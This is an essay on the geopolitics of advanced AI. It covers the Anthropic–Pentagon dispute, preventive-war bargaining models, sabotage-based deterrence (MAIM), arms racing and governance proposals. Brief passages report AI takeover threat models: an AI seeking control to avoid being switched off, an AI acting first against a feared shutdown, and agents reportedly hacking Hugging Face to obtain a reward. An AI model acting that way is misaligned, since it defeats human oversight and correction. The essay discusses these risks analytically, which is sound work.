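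The new contract wording did not allow Anthropic's two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explained the exceptions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anybody's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because present models are too unreliable, and he accepted that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. According to Amodei, the department had threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to use emergency powers to make it remove the restrictions.

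Hegseth announced the designation the next day. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that, as far as the company knew, its exceptions had not affected any government mission.

There is a serious democratic argument for the government's position, since voters elect a president to command the armed forces and nobody elected Amodei. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful uses of its AI if the military depends on it. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, and said the exceptions concerned broad types of use rather than particular operations. The two sides therefore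 disagree about whether a supplier may rule out a category of lawful use, and about how far the law adequately limits what a government does with AI.

American courts have also disagreed, though under different laws. In August, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record justifying its actions "slim". According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority worried that a model with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make an important military operation fail.

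ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals court judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to the request.

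This looks like competition working against scruples, since the government excluded a supplier for placing limits on its product. The Pentagon also had other suppliers to turn to, and announced a deal with OpenAI around the same time. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But it has since raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, so scruples that offend a very powerful customer need not ruin a company. Civilian customers are important here, because a company that sold only to armies would have found it much harder to refuse.

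### Well-intentioned towards whom?

Neither side in this dispute would look well-intentioned to everybody. Amodei objected to mass surveillance of Americans, but supported lawful intelligence work abroad and wrote that he wanted AI to help "defeat our autocratic adversaries". Hegseth's strategy called for American "Military AI Dominance". An American might see two patriots who disagreed about how cautious to be, but a Chinese official might care more that both wanted AI to give America an advantage over its adversaries.

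In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), China's foreign ministry accused the United States of starting wars, interfering in other countries' politics and using export controls to hold back Chinese technology. The ministry has an obvious interest in making its rival look bad, but many of the wars and interventions it listed did happen. The Chinese also remember how better-armed countries treated China in the nineteenth century. A Chinese leader could therefore want AI as good as America's without planning any conquest.

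China's neighbours have reasons to doubt its intentions as well. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of its claims in the South China Sea, and China ignored the ruling. It threatens to take Taiwan by force if necessary. The government detained very large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, where it used AI to help monitor the population. Chinese officials describe these policies as defending the country's territory and preventing terrorism, much as American officials describe their own uses of force as self-defence.

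Smaller states often judge the great powers by which one is closer or more threatening. Estonia and Taiwan have good reason to want the United States to stay ahead. Denmark used to have few doubts about the United States, but in January 2025 Donald Trump, about to return to office, refused to rule out using force to take Greenland. The United States has since attacked Venezuela and Iran. In Southeast Asia, opinion is almost evenly divided. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics and business people whether their region should align with China or the United States if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, and in 2025, 52.3% chose the United States.

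Despite these disagreements, some powerful states behave better than others. American troops left France when it withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966 and told them to go, whereas the Soviet army invaded Hungary when it tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956. That difference matters enormously to a weaker country. But the United States had helped to overthrow Guatemala's elected government only two years before the invasion of Hungary, so its treatment of France was a poor guide to how it would treat every country.

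A country can be well-intentioned towards its citizens and allies but not towards others, and its intentions can change when it elects a new government. Few great powers have gone long without using superior power to subjugate others, so few would count as well-intentioned by that strict standard. Liberal democracies have a reasonable claim to be well-intentioned in the weaker sense of being less likely to do this than the available alternatives, though people in the countries they have attacked may disagree.

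## Could fear of a rival's lead cause a war?

Even a well-intentioned country could frighten its rivals by taking the lead in AI, because they would have to guess how it would behave once nobody could stop it. If they expected the worst, they might start a preventive war, attacking now for fear that the leader would later be too strong. Political scientists have a fairly precise account of when a preventive war makes sense for the attacker. Whether it would make sense against a leader in AI depends on how quickly the lead grows, how much damage the war would do and what the rivals believe.

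### Why rational states fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states that agree on their chances of winning should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 10, each has a 50% chance of winning, and each would suffer losses worth 1 in a war. Fighting is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 4. In his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon asked why states don't always find such a division.

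Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two main answers to AI. One is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to exaggerate it. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same planes over a military parade more than once to make its air force look larger. If each side in the example thought it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 7 − 1 = 6 from a war, and no division of 10 could give them both that much.

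Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, in which an actor can't convince others that it will keep a promise once it would gain by breaking it. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, fast shift in power can cause a war for this reason, even if both sides know everything about each other.

Suppose the territory yields 1 a year for ever, and each state values next year's income at 0.9 times this year's. The territory is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Fighting costs the declining state 1. It has a 50% chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth half of 10, minus 1, or 4. Next year its chance will fall to 10%, so fighting then will be worth 10% of 10, minus 1, or nothing. Its rival can offer it at most the whole of this year's income, which is 1, and from next year has no reason to give it more than it could get by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth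 at most 1, so the declining state attacks.

| Chance of winning next year | Cost of war | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 45% | 1 | 4 | 4.15 | Peace is possible |
| 10% | 5 | 0 | 1 | Peace is possible |

In the first row, both states would gain if the rival could promise the declining state about a third of the territory's income from next year on. But the rival would keep only 6.7 by honouring that promise, and by then it could expect 9 − 1 = 8 from a war. The declining state can work this out, so it doesn't believe the promise.

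How fast the declining state's chance falls matters as well as how far. If it fell by five percentage points a year, it would reach the same 10% after eight years, but fighting would not be better than waiting in any of those years.

The third row shows why nuclear weapons might deter a preventive war: if war is costly enough, even a state facing a steep decline does better to wait. But this assumes that losing the territory is the worst thing that can happen. A government might regard its own overthrow as much worse, say −10. If it were certain its rival would overthrow it next year, waiting would be worth 1 − 9 = −8. A war that cost 5 and gave it an even chance of victory or overthrow would be worth −5, so the government would fight. It would still wait if the war cost 20.

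### What rivals would know about AI

AI could produce an unusually severe commitment problem. Delaney points out that when a country breaks a treaty, others usually become less willing to trade and cooperate with it, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore their reaction. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would be more likely than not to gain such an advantage. One of his readers, who had also investigated the question, put the chance below 10%, mainly because nuclear deterrence would be hard to overcome.

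Fear of a decisive lead could cause a war even if such a lead were impossible. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, argue that the risk of an extreme response depends on how threatening American AI looks to other countries. In the example, the declining state compares war with what it expects to get by waiting, so a false expectation would make it attack just as a true one would.

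According to Patell and Guest, a rival might doubt that such a lead is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose the rival thinks each of these claims has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5%. If the rival would keep nothing if all three were true and half the territory's value otherwise, waiting would be worth about 4.4, more than the 4 it would get by fighting. At 60% each, the combined chance rises to 22% and waiting is worth only 3.9, so the rival attacks. Modest changes in the rival's estimates can therefore change its decision, at least when the losses from war are small.

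Rivals can see only part of an AI project. Delaney notes that satellite images give a reasonable idea of how much computing power a country has, but not of which algorithms it runs or what its unreleased models can do. Spies could learn some of this. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Nobody has a comparable measurement for what an AI system might do.

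Even the developer may not know how much its AI adds to its power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that tests of AI are imprecise and that countries could draw different conclusions from them. One country might enter a crisis unaware that the other had already broken into its computers. Both countries could then go to war expecting to win.

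More openness would probably help, but not always. Delaney concedes that a rival might become more worried as it learned more, which seems likely if it found the leader further ahead than it had thought. The rival could also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest quote research on Chinese military experts' reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The experts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, although DeepMind was a private business in London. So the American government could face an attack over a project it did not direct.

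### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will forcibly stop a rival from developing superintelligence alone, through cyberattacks on its data centres or even physical strikes. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

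This second finding fits the bargaining model. A country with the only AGI would be at the height of its power and would expect to decline as others caught up. It would also know that the technology worked, and might have better weapons because of it. A country without AGI would have to attack a stronger opponent over something that might never exist. General Groves was thinking like the leading country when he wanted to destroy other countries' atomic programmes while America had a monopoly. If Burdette and Demelash are right, the followers may have more reason to fear a preventive attack than the leader does.

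Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the country that is behind would attack the leader. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI project, and bombing data centres would be extremely dangerous because the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. Either country seems unlikely to take that risk to stop an activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A crisis over Taiwan could also turn into a war more easily if both sides thought that control of the island's chip factories would decide the race.

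The reposted RAND summary *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about how large or close the danger is might make preventive action especially tempting to leaders, or discourage them from taking great risks. According to the newsletter Import AI, people who advise governments face an uncomfortable choice, because explaining how powerful AI may become helps leaders prepare for it but could also convince them that they must attack.

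The low estimate of the risk of war is more plausible for China and the United States because a nuclear war would be so destructive. But the estimate may not stay low, because it depends partly on leaders' current doubts about AI, and more capable AI would give them reason to change their minds.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. The idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is that no state would try to gain dominance through AI if it expected its rivals to disable its project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks, and attack data centres physically only as a last resort. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed.

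In the bargaining model, MAIM would work by preventing the shift in power, so no country would have to trust another's promise about what it would do afterwards. Its supporters claim that MAIM already exists between states and that governments should make it more stable. They hope the leading countries would then develop AI slowly and at about the same pace.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument for MAIM into three steps, each of which assumes the one before. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that MAIM works. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China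 sabotages or attacks American AI and the United States does not back down. These are one person's guesses, but they show that someone can find MAIM fairly plausible and still think it has a substantial chance of going badly wrong.

China would first have to notice the danger in time. Delaney thinks this likely if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, since China has capable spies and American companies are not very secure. But a sudden breakthrough could catch China unprepared. Many influential people there also doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so China might watch the right data centres and still miss what was happening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM could slow AI down but not stop it permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make advanced AI without enormous data centres, leaving states with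 no obvious target.

The need for detection also gives supporters of MAIM an awkward reason to want weak security. Delaney suggests they might advise companies not to seek the highest level of protection, so that rivals could see the companies' work and disable it without missiles. But rivals who can easily watch a company can also easily steal from it. A stolen model might narrow the leader's advantage, which could reduce the reason for war, or it might reach a terrorist group.

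Deciding what should provoke an attack is also difficult. An AI project grows gradually, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a single unmistakable event. The leader could add a few more chips or train a slightly larger model each month, and never take a step that seemed worth a war. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none would. A state could also begin with minor sabotage to show that its rival was approaching the limit. This is reasonable, although nobody has the experience with superintelligence that air forces have gained from decades of incursions.

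Both sides would also have to understand the theory. If American officials thought of their most advanced AI as a commercial product, they might see Chinese sabotage as an unprovoked attack on the economy. Data centres serve banks, hospitals and armed forces as well as AI researchers, so the attacker would find it harder to convince the victim that the attack had a limited purpose.

The danger of escalation could grow as security improved. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if companies used AI to protect themselves against hackers and saboteurs, missiles might be the only remaining threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was hiding an advanced project there. They still think MAIM deserves study, because it could buy time to make AI safer and an unrestrained race might also cause a nuclear war. They can't say whether MAIM or an unrestrained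 race is more dangerous.

Other critics prefer not to rely on threats of preventive war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on surviving whatever happens without a strategic disaster, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

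### Three dangers of racing

A country could also try to get so far ahead that its rivals have no time to respond. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in such a race: the country might lose, it might provoke a war, or the AI might escape human control.

A country that races towards superintelligence might lose, because at most one competitor can finish first and trying to win may create a stronger competitor. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing, at least in public, and that the story of a race comes mostly from American politicians and companies. The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. But if American leaders keep announcing a race, China may decide it has to join. A supporter of racing could reply that a government planning a surprise would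 keep quiet about it, so public statements are limited evidence of what China is doing.

A race could cause war by speeding up the shift in power and leaving less time to negotiate. It might also encourage governments to automate more military decisions, which would leave commanders less time to correct a mistake in a crisis.

Third, Rendall and colleagues warn that although a state with a decisive lead might take command of all the others, the AI might end up in command instead. This danger has no close parallel in earlier arms races. An AI would not need to hate people to seek control, because it could achieve more of almost any goal with more resources and without humans who might switch it off. A race would leave less time for research on alignment (making AI do what people intend) and, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, give developers a reason to take fewer precautions.

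OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that AI will knowingly break rules to get a reward. Hacking a company is far less serious than taking over the world, and they accept that the probability of a takeover is very uncertain. But they think a takeover could do so much harm that governments should take the risk seriously even if it is unlikely.

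The least cautious developer might decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one went ahead would be about 40%. Fear of losing could make this worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare that fear to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and worry that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

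Humans could even be in the position of the declining state. If people feared that an AI would soon be too powerful to stop, they might try to shut it down while they still could. If the AI expected this, it would have a reason to act first. Each might prefer to cooperate, but neither could rely on the other's promises.

### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually accept that AI is dangerous, but they think it would be worse to let somebody else develop it first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this disagreement as a simple game. The table gives a country's payoff for each combination of choices.

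| | Rival doesn't race | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **As supporters of racing see it** | | |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
| Don't race | 3 | 0 |
| **After allowing for the dangers and a less valuable victory** | | |
| Race | 3 | 1 |
| Don't race | 3 | 0 |

With the first set of payoffs, racing is better whatever the rival does, although both countries would prefer that neither raced. With the second set, racing has no advantage against a rival that doesn't race, but it is still never worse, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. These payoffs therefore support restraint only if a country's choice affects what its rival does, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe. Suppose the rival would race with 80% probability if the country raced and 20% if it didn't. Racing would then be worth 1.4 on average and restraint 2.4. If the rival's probability of racing were 80% either way,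 racing would be worth 1.4 and restraint 0.6. Much of the argument is about whether China would respond to American restraint.

Supporters also argue that racing could make AI safer. Researchers can learn more about aligning advanced systems once they have some to study, and those systems may help with the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment to spend extra time on safety, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

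Aschenbrenner's plan is partly sensible, since a country that is just ahead of its rival can't safely pause for long. But Rendall and colleagues object that the plan also depends on China letting the United States get far ahead without attacking, and then either accepting American rules or being weak enough to overthrow with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and avoid becoming a dictatorship. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

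Racing might also shorten the period when countries don't know what AI can do. Kreps and colleagues consider whether this period before AGI is more dangerous than the race. If it is, getting through it quickly could make a war based on mistaken estimates less likely. But a faster shift in power would make the commitment problem worse, even if everyone's estimates were correct.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a race to build superintelligence attractive also make it dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then a rival has good reason to attack before the leading state builds it.

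A supporter could answer that the rival might not share these assumptions. If China doubted that superintelligence was possible or decisive, it might not attack, and the United States could take the lead before China changed its mind. But American leaders would have to act on a belief while hoping that China did not adopt it. President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, has already expressed that belief publicly, proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

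## Who should hold such power?

Arguments about racing usually assume that one actor will end up with far better AI than anyone else, so the outcome depends on which one. If several actors had similarly advanced AI instead, nobody would have to trust a single winner, but each additional actor might misuse it.

Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that no one can stop. The total risk is then 1% with one holder and 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, with fifty. If this risk were the only consideration, it would be best to have one holder or none.

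The result can reverse if the other holders can resist. Suppose the catastrophe is an attempt to conquer everyone, and each of the other holders has a chance r of stopping it. With n holders, the chance that somebody's attempt succeeds is:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ

| Number of holders | Nobody can resist | Each other holder has a 5% chance of stopping an attack | Each other holder has a 20% chance |
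|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 5% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.0% | Under 0.001% |

In the last column, five holders are twice as dangerous as one, but fifty are far safer. The second column fits an engineered disease, which other countries can't repel just by being strong. The last column fits an invasion better. People who want few holders tend to worry about diseases and terrorists, while people who want many tend to worry about conquest and coups.

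The table leaves out some important possibilities. Other holders might join the aggressor instead of resisting, or the same flaw might disable all their AI systems at once. A lone holder might also behave worse because it had nobody to fear. If that raised its chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 10%, five holders would be safer even if none of them could resist.

### Leadership by democracies

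Many people in the American AI industry want a group of democracies to hold the most advanced AI. Dario Amodei called this group an "entente" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Its members would secure their supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. They would also share the benefits of AI with a growing number of countries that supported them. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

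Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a more explicit bargain. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. In return, China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence.

The best argument for this arrangement is that somebody will probably lead, and elected governments are less likely than dictators to abuse the position. Several democracies could also restrain each other. Unlike a treaty with China, the plan can start without a rival's consent. Anthropic spoke of "the need for democracies to keep the lead" after a 2025 summit in Paris, and in May 2026 it called for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

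Aschenbrenner's bargain faces the commitment problem, because the United States would promise not to interfere at the moment when China could no longer punish it for breaking the promise. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and against American security interests, mainly because he thinks developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

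Others dispute that democracies are the good side. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, complained that Amodei wanted to strengthen the military of a country whose president had just invaded another. Amodei shares some of this concern. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it was deeply unclear whether humanity's political systems were mature enough for such power. According to The Decoder, he wanted democracies to use AI only in ways that would not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In February 2026, the American government designated his company a supply chain risk after it insisted on two limits of this kind. The United States, the entente's strongest member, would therefore have to accept restraints that it recently refused.

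### A balance between rivals

A balance of power doesn't require either side to be good. If two rivals each have a 1% chance of attacking and a 90% chance of defeating the other's attack, the risk that one conquers the other is about 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% risk from a lone holder. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would preserve such a balance by threatening to sabotage anyone who tried to get too far ahead.

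The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, wants the United States and China to negotiate arms control for AI and use their joint dominance to stop models as capable as Claude Mythos from spreading. His precedent is the agreement of the late 1960s to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. American companies would also have to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

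The balance depends on the rivals staying nearly level. Ferguson thinks that even a six-month American lead could make China fear a devastating cyberattack and act first. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, dare the United States to resist, and eventually gain control of the island's chip factories without invading.

Ferguson accepts that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits on its nuclear forces until it had caught up. He believes China should want an agreement sooner because being behind makes it vulnerable. But an agreement that froze present positions would favour the United States, so China might well prefer to catch up first. The United States might refuse too. Ferguson argues that it can't afford an arms race because it spends more on debt interest than on defence, but this has not yet made its leaders more cautious.

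Even a stable balance between two rivals would give little protection to anyone else. Although neither could conquer the other, they might divide smaller countries between them, and each government could still use AI against its own citizens.

### Wide access and defensive technology

Supporters of wide access want enough people to have advanced AI that no government or company can dominate the rest. Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thought openness could make it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits. He also warned that it could narrow the gap between competitors and leave them less time for precautions. He therefore most favoured partial openness, in which developers share their safety methods and let outsiders examine their plans.

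Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, focuses more on what people do with the technology. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he argued for speeding up inventions that protect people without giving anyone power over others, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and local supplies of food and energy. He called this approach "d/acc". He thinks places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland, have tended to be freer. In the table above, the risk with ten holders falls from 6.1% to 1.3% when each holder's chance of stopping an attack rises from 5% to 20%. Better defences might make wide access safe without anyone having to decide who deserves AI.

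The main weakness is that defences have to arrive in time, and nobody is in charge of making sure they do. Buterin partly accepted this in a follow-up essay in January 2025. Although he is a prominent supporter of decentralisation, he suggested that the world might need a central mechanism to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency.

A less radical approach is to keep access wide without publishing every model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. A company could sell access while refusing dangerous requests, but its customers would have to trust it not to cut them off.

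### If defence is impossible

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if someone invented a technology that was easy to use and nearly impossible to defend against. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of good and bad). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but if people could have made them at home from ordinary materials, cities might not have survived.

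Bostrom thinks three features of the present world would make a black ball disastrous. Governments can't reliably stop people from doing things in private, nobody can reliably stop governments, and a few of the world's billions of people will want to cause destruction. He doubts that anyone could change every person's motives, so he considers much stronger policing and global governance.

Stronger policing would deal with individuals. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers alert officials to anything suspicious. Global governance would deal with states, for instance if each had a strong reason to strike first, or if one refused to police its own citizens. He argues that if a black ball exists, civilisation may not survive if people stay free from surveillance and states stay independent, though he doesn't claim that one certainly exists.

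Bostrom acknowledges that a government with these powers could become a tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a totalitarian world government would be especially hard to remove. Past totalitarian states had freer and richer neighbours, whose example encouraged people to want reform. A world government would have no neighbours, and better surveillance would help it find opponents. AI that replaced soldiers and officials would make it even harder to remove.

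Suppose the world has a 1% chance each year of drawing a black ball and being destroyed, which adds up to 63% over a century. A strong world government cuts this to 0.2% a year, or 18% over the century. But if it also has a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance of either disaster over the century is 50%. If the risk of tyranny were 1% a year instead, the world would be worse off than with no world government. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good way of estimating the real ones. Still, the example supports using narrow controls where those would work. An international body that supervised orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, would remove part of the danger and have few of the powers a tyrant needs.

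### A jointly controlled project

Several governments could also control one AI project together. They would still count as a single holder of power, but anybody who wanted to misuse the AI would need other people's consent. Suppose 10% of democratic leaders would seize permanent power if they could. The chance that a single leader is dangerous would then be 10%, while the chance that a majority of nine leaders is dangerous would be less than 0.1%, if they had equal votes and independent characters.

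Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a similar argument for coalitions of democracies. Its model is Intelsat, which several governments founded in 1964 to build a satellite communications network. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project, hire one or more companies to build the AI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The aim is to get far enough ahead that the project could slow down at dangerous moments.

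The United States would have 52% of the votes, so it could decide most things alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Any four founders could therefore block them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but leaders of every founding country could shut them all down. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, so that no government could take it and leave.

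The 52% share makes the proposal more acceptable to the United States but weakens the case for a coalition. The character of one country's leader would matter most for ordinary decisions, as it would without the project. The other founders would have a check on major decisions, provided the switches worked and American engineers couldn't soon build the same AI again at home. Forethought tentatively considers this kind of project the best feasible arrangement, but worries that it might be slow and incompetent, or concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

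In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) favours shared ownership through the stock market. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, charities and governments around the world would buy shares in them. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Foreign investors would have a reason to want the project to succeed, and rich and powerful Americans who owned shares would have a reason to oppose nationalisation.

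Bostrom's strongest argument is that this arrangement resembles what already exists, so governments could begin without years of negotiation. It relies on property rights, which courts have enforced for centuries, whereas a new international body would have to prove itself during a crisis. But the host government could still forbid exports or break its promise, especially if the company became essential to national security. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments remote shutdown switches, much as Forethought does. A government with overwhelming military power might still care little about what the company's investors thought.

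### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Governments have tried before to agree on joint control of a decisive technology. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists proposed that an international authority should control every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, starting with uranium mines. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a tougher version to the United Nations that June. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed a different plan.

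| Issue | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The authority would own or manage dangerous plants and inspect countries freely | Each government would police itself |
| Sanctions | Swift and certain international punishment | Each country would punish violators under its own laws |
| Veto | No country could veto punishment for a violation | The great powers would keep their vetoes |
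| Order | Establish controls first, then dispose of American bombs | Ban and destroy the bombs first, then negotiate controls |

Each country had sensible reasons for its position. Baruch thought a ban without punishment would be worthless, and that the Soviet Union would use a veto to protect itself. The Soviet Union expected most members of the authority and the Security Council to side with the United States, its main rival. Accepting the plan without a veto would have let those members manage part of Soviet industry and decide when to punish the Soviet Union.

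The disagreement over the order of the steps was at least as hard to resolve. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. If the United States then broke its promise, it would have known which sites to bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any, though American scientists would still have known how to make more.

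In December 1946 the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not carry out the plan without Soviet cooperation. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists had started their first nuclear reactor. Stalin wanted a bomb and might have rejected any plan that denied him one. The Americans also showed little willingness to take risks for an agreement, and in July they had tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

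Intelsat succeeded partly because it didn't need the Soviet Union, whose rival satellite network, Intersputnik, did Intelsat's members little harm. But a rival AI project could keep the race going, so a joint project without China might have the same problem as the entente, with more members.

Rendall and colleagues note that proposals to pool advanced AI research face some of the same obstacles as the plans of 1946. AI is harder to pool in one way, because inspectors can watch a bomb being dismantled but can't easily prove that nobody kept a copy of a model. It may be easier in another, because advanced chips come from very few factories and inspectors could count them. Countries could then place chips under joint supervision a few at a time, so neither side would have to give up its whole advantage before seeing whether the other kept its word.

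### Sharing benefits and sharing control

Most countries have neither frontier AI nor a realistic chance of building it soon. They might receive some of the benefits, such as money, medicines and cheap access to models. They might also receive some control, such as votes or a way to stop the AI. A country's share of the benefits can be very different from its share of the control. Bostrom suggests selling several classes of share, with up to 1,000 votes per share in the most powerful class. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

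Forethought would give 10% of its project's shares to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Half would go to these countries in equal parts and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India would receive about 0.9% of the project for its 1.4 billion people. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, so India would have to invest to get a seat. Its shares could still make many Indians much richer, but their country would depend on decisions made elsewhere. A country that broke the rules would lose access to AI and all AI-related trade.

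These gifts are partly meant to encourage restraint, since a country that profits from the project has less reason to steal its model or start a careless rival. The project is also fairer than one run by the American government. Bostrom points out that 95.8% of the world's people would have no say in an American government project. He estimates that it would distribute ownership and influence even more unequally than the world's shares, which are already very unequally distributed.

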